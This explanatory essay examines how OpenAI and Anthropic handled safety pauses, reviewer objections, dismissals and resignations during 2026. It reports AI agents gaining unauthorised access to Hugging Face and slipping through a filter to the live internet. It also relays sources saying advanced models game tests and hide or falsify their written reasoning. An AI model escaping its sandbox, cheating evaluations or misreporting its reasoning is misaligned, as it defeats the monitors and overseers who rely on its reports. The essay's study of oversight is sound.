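Staff pressure may have contributed too. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. Neither comment proves that the letter changed the decision, but a company may find it much harder to ignore or punish 1,300 people than one reviewer.

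The threshold delayed Astra's release only briefly. On September 1 OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company now said that Astra had reached the critical level. By September 9 the model was public, and OpenAI had already begun training a more powerful one. A delay and a new safeguard might be the right outcome if the restriction works.

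Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion that August. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it said in a 186-page report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake.

### Pausing unless someone can explain the alarm

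One of OpenAI's August changes works much like Toyota's cord. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing and alert staff if a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the rule, nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, and no employee has to be the one who objected. The rule also gives staff a reason to investigate quickly, since a pause follows if they do nothing. But people who are tired of interruptions may start to dismiss alarms too easily. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat could catch this.

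The rule covers training and testing, where a pause might last an hour. OpenAI has not promised to postpone a product launch whenever a reviewer's question remains unanswered. For the reviewer on Monday, an equivalent rule for launches might automatically postpone the release if the product team could not explain the one remaining case of password misuse by Wednesday evening.

### The halt from September 20 to October 1

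The August security upgrades did not prevent another escape (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On September 20, an agent practising a search task on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet" (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The company stopped that training run, then halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further weaknesses. It ended the halt on October 1.

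An incident triggered this pause, but the written safety case probably made the decision easier. It contained an assumption that one event could disprove, so staff did not have to argue about how dangerous the model was in general. The product team in the Monday meeting could make a similar commitment by writing that the agent never uses a saved password without the user's confirmation. One confirmed violation would then cancel the approval until someone fixed the fault.

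Governments can also slow a release. The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack* reports that Sam Altman told staff OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. Officials would approve each customer's access.

| Decision | Reported trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model's behavior after launch, not the testers' earlier doubts | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
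| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A government request | Limited preview before wider release |
| Model for long tasks, July 2026 | Failures while staff were using it | Pause in staff access |
| Astra, August 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and a possible "Critical" rating | Training pause, delay, then release with restrictions |
| Most capable models, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | Halt until October 1 |
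| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Bad behavior in safety tests | Cancellation |

None of the 2026 public accounts cites a reviewer's objection as the reason for a delay. The accounts fit two explanations. The absence could be a good sign, because thresholds and automatic rules are supposed to spare people a confrontation. Or OpenAI may prefer to attribute a delay to an event, even if an employee had been arguing for the delay for weeks.

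### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, the day OpenAI ended its halt, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. They have described the reasons they received:

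- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang says that the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and says she had asked the IT department to remove it.

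OpenAI disputes their version. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company found a pattern of violations of its information-handling rules and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly different statement, that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that the work with METR was part of the dispute, though perhaps a small one.

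In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

This is a dispute about retaliation rather than an override, because nobody has reported that any of the three tried to block a release. The public evidence doesn't settle it. It would help to know how OpenAI treated similar breaches by employees who had not worked with outsiders. The company may have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but a neutral investigator could read them and publish only a conclusion.

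The dismissals could discourage other employees, whatever the real reason for them. Colleagues know that two of the three had dealt with outside safety groups, but not exactly what rules the three broke. The letter described current staff as "afraid to speak", although people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses to the company's mood. A reviewer who fears the same treatment will expect objecting to do more harm to their career, even if OpenAI would never punish an objection.

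*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The request does not give the three a way to challenge their dismissal. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the wider problem is that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outside investigators could change that, but only if employees feel free to talk to them.

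A pause is weak evidence that employees can dissent safely. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for 11 days because of a safety problem, and around the same time it dismissed two people who had investigated an earlier safety problem. Even if both decisions were right, the pause does not show how the company would treat someone who demanded one.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced the decision on social media and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff did understand but believed they had to reach superintelligence before a less careful company did.

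Nolan reported public comments by two employees, both still at Anthropic at the time, that supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

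Senior Anthropic staff can evidently criticise the whole AI industry in public without immediately losing their jobs. This is encouraging, but a general warning doesn't delay a product team's launch, as blocking a product would. Hubinger and Marks were also well-known team leaders, much like the two NASA officials who voted against the 2006 shuttle launch.

Coxon resigned in protest against the race as a whole. Nolan doesn't describe any objection to a specific release or any attempt to use Anthropic's internal channels, so the case doesn't show how well those channels work. The resignation did bring Coxon's argument to people outside the company. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council invited Coxon to testify in October, as the council considered several AI safety bills.

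### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

Mills reported on November 24 that more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some employees thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Their technical argument is that the usual safety checks become less reliable as models improve. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model may find ways to pass by cheating. Researchers also read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. If that is right, a reviewer may have good reason to object even when the test report is clean, as the GPT-4o testers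 did, but with far more at stake.

Mills's report can't establish how common these doubts are. Its two dozen sources included people outside the two companies, and happy employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. If the companies employed 10,000 people between them, two dozen would be about a quarter of 1 percent. The doubts are easier to believe, because named people have expressed similar ones. Altman, for example, had said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued goals their developers did not intend.

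The companies did not deny that the problem exists. OpenAI cited its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's point weakens a proposal Mills describes, to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only limited access to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also not yet public. A reviewer who can block only the public release could not have blocked the tests that led to the break-in. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a compulsory evaluation of the model's behavior before more employees could use it. This check is more useful because it comes earlier, but it would protect against a reckless executive only if that executive could not waive it.

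### Share prices, rivals and scarce experts

Both companies were preparing to go public during these disputes. In September Nolan reported possible valuations of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, which has since gone public, and more than $1 trillion for OpenAI. Executives therefore had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

Owning company shares can affect a reviewer's judgment even if nobody retaliates. If a reviewer owns $2 million in shares and cancelling a launch would cut the price by 1 percent, blocking the launch costs the reviewer $20,000. A disaster after launch might cut the price by much more, so owning shares can also make a reviewer more careful. But the price reflects only the harm the company expects to pay for through lost customers, fines or lawsuits, so a reviewer who cares mainly about the share price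 may overlook harm to everyone else.

Competition can also keep reviewers silent. A reviewer who is confident that an objection would succeed and go unpunished may still not raise it, because they expect a less careful rival to launch first. Protection from retaliation and a duty to answer objections do not address that belief. An agreement that slowed several companies at once might, and many of the employees who signed the July letter wanted one.

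Scarce experts have some power because a company that ignores them may lose them. Axios lists four senior people in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, but does not give their reasons. A departure may worry executives, but it also removes someone who could have objected to the next launch. A small team can lose much of its knowledge this way. If only two people understand how a model hides its reasoning, the company may not be able to replace either of them before the next review.

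### Blocks that nobody hears about

The cases above all became public, and they give a distorted picture of how often executives override reviewers. Suppose reviewers at a company object to 12 updates in a year. The product teams fix eight of these before launch, and executives quietly postpone two more. Executives release the last two anyway, and one of them causes a scandal. Outsiders hear only about that update, where the reviewers were right and executives overrode them. They don't know that executives overrode only two of the 12 objections.

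A model may stay unreleased without having failed a review. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains experimental versions it does not intend to release. Counting all of these versions as blocked releases would make Anthropic's reviewers look far stricter than they are.

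OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the August pause don't include the number of launches its reviewers had opposed. The chair of its board's safety committee has testified to two formal requests for a delay, but readers learn little from that number without knowing how many releases the committee considered and whether the delays took place. A company could publish yearly totals for reviews, objections, delays and overrides without revealing anything about a particular model.

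Staff opinion is just as hard to measure from letters and interviews. In the nuclear regulator's 2015 survey, about 62 percent of respondents were willing to use its dissent procedures. The 1,300 signatures on the July letter can't be converted into a similar percentage, because they don't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. Signing a letter about the whole industry also doesn't show that someone would trust their own company's reporting line.

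A useful survey would ask staff whether they know how to object to a release, whether they would do it, and what happened to the last person they saw try. It should report safety reviewers' answers separately, since an engineer who never reviews launches may have little idea what blocking one is like. But in a team of eight, a result of 12.5 percent represents one person, and a manager might guess who it was. An outside organisation could combine the answers from several companies before publishing them.
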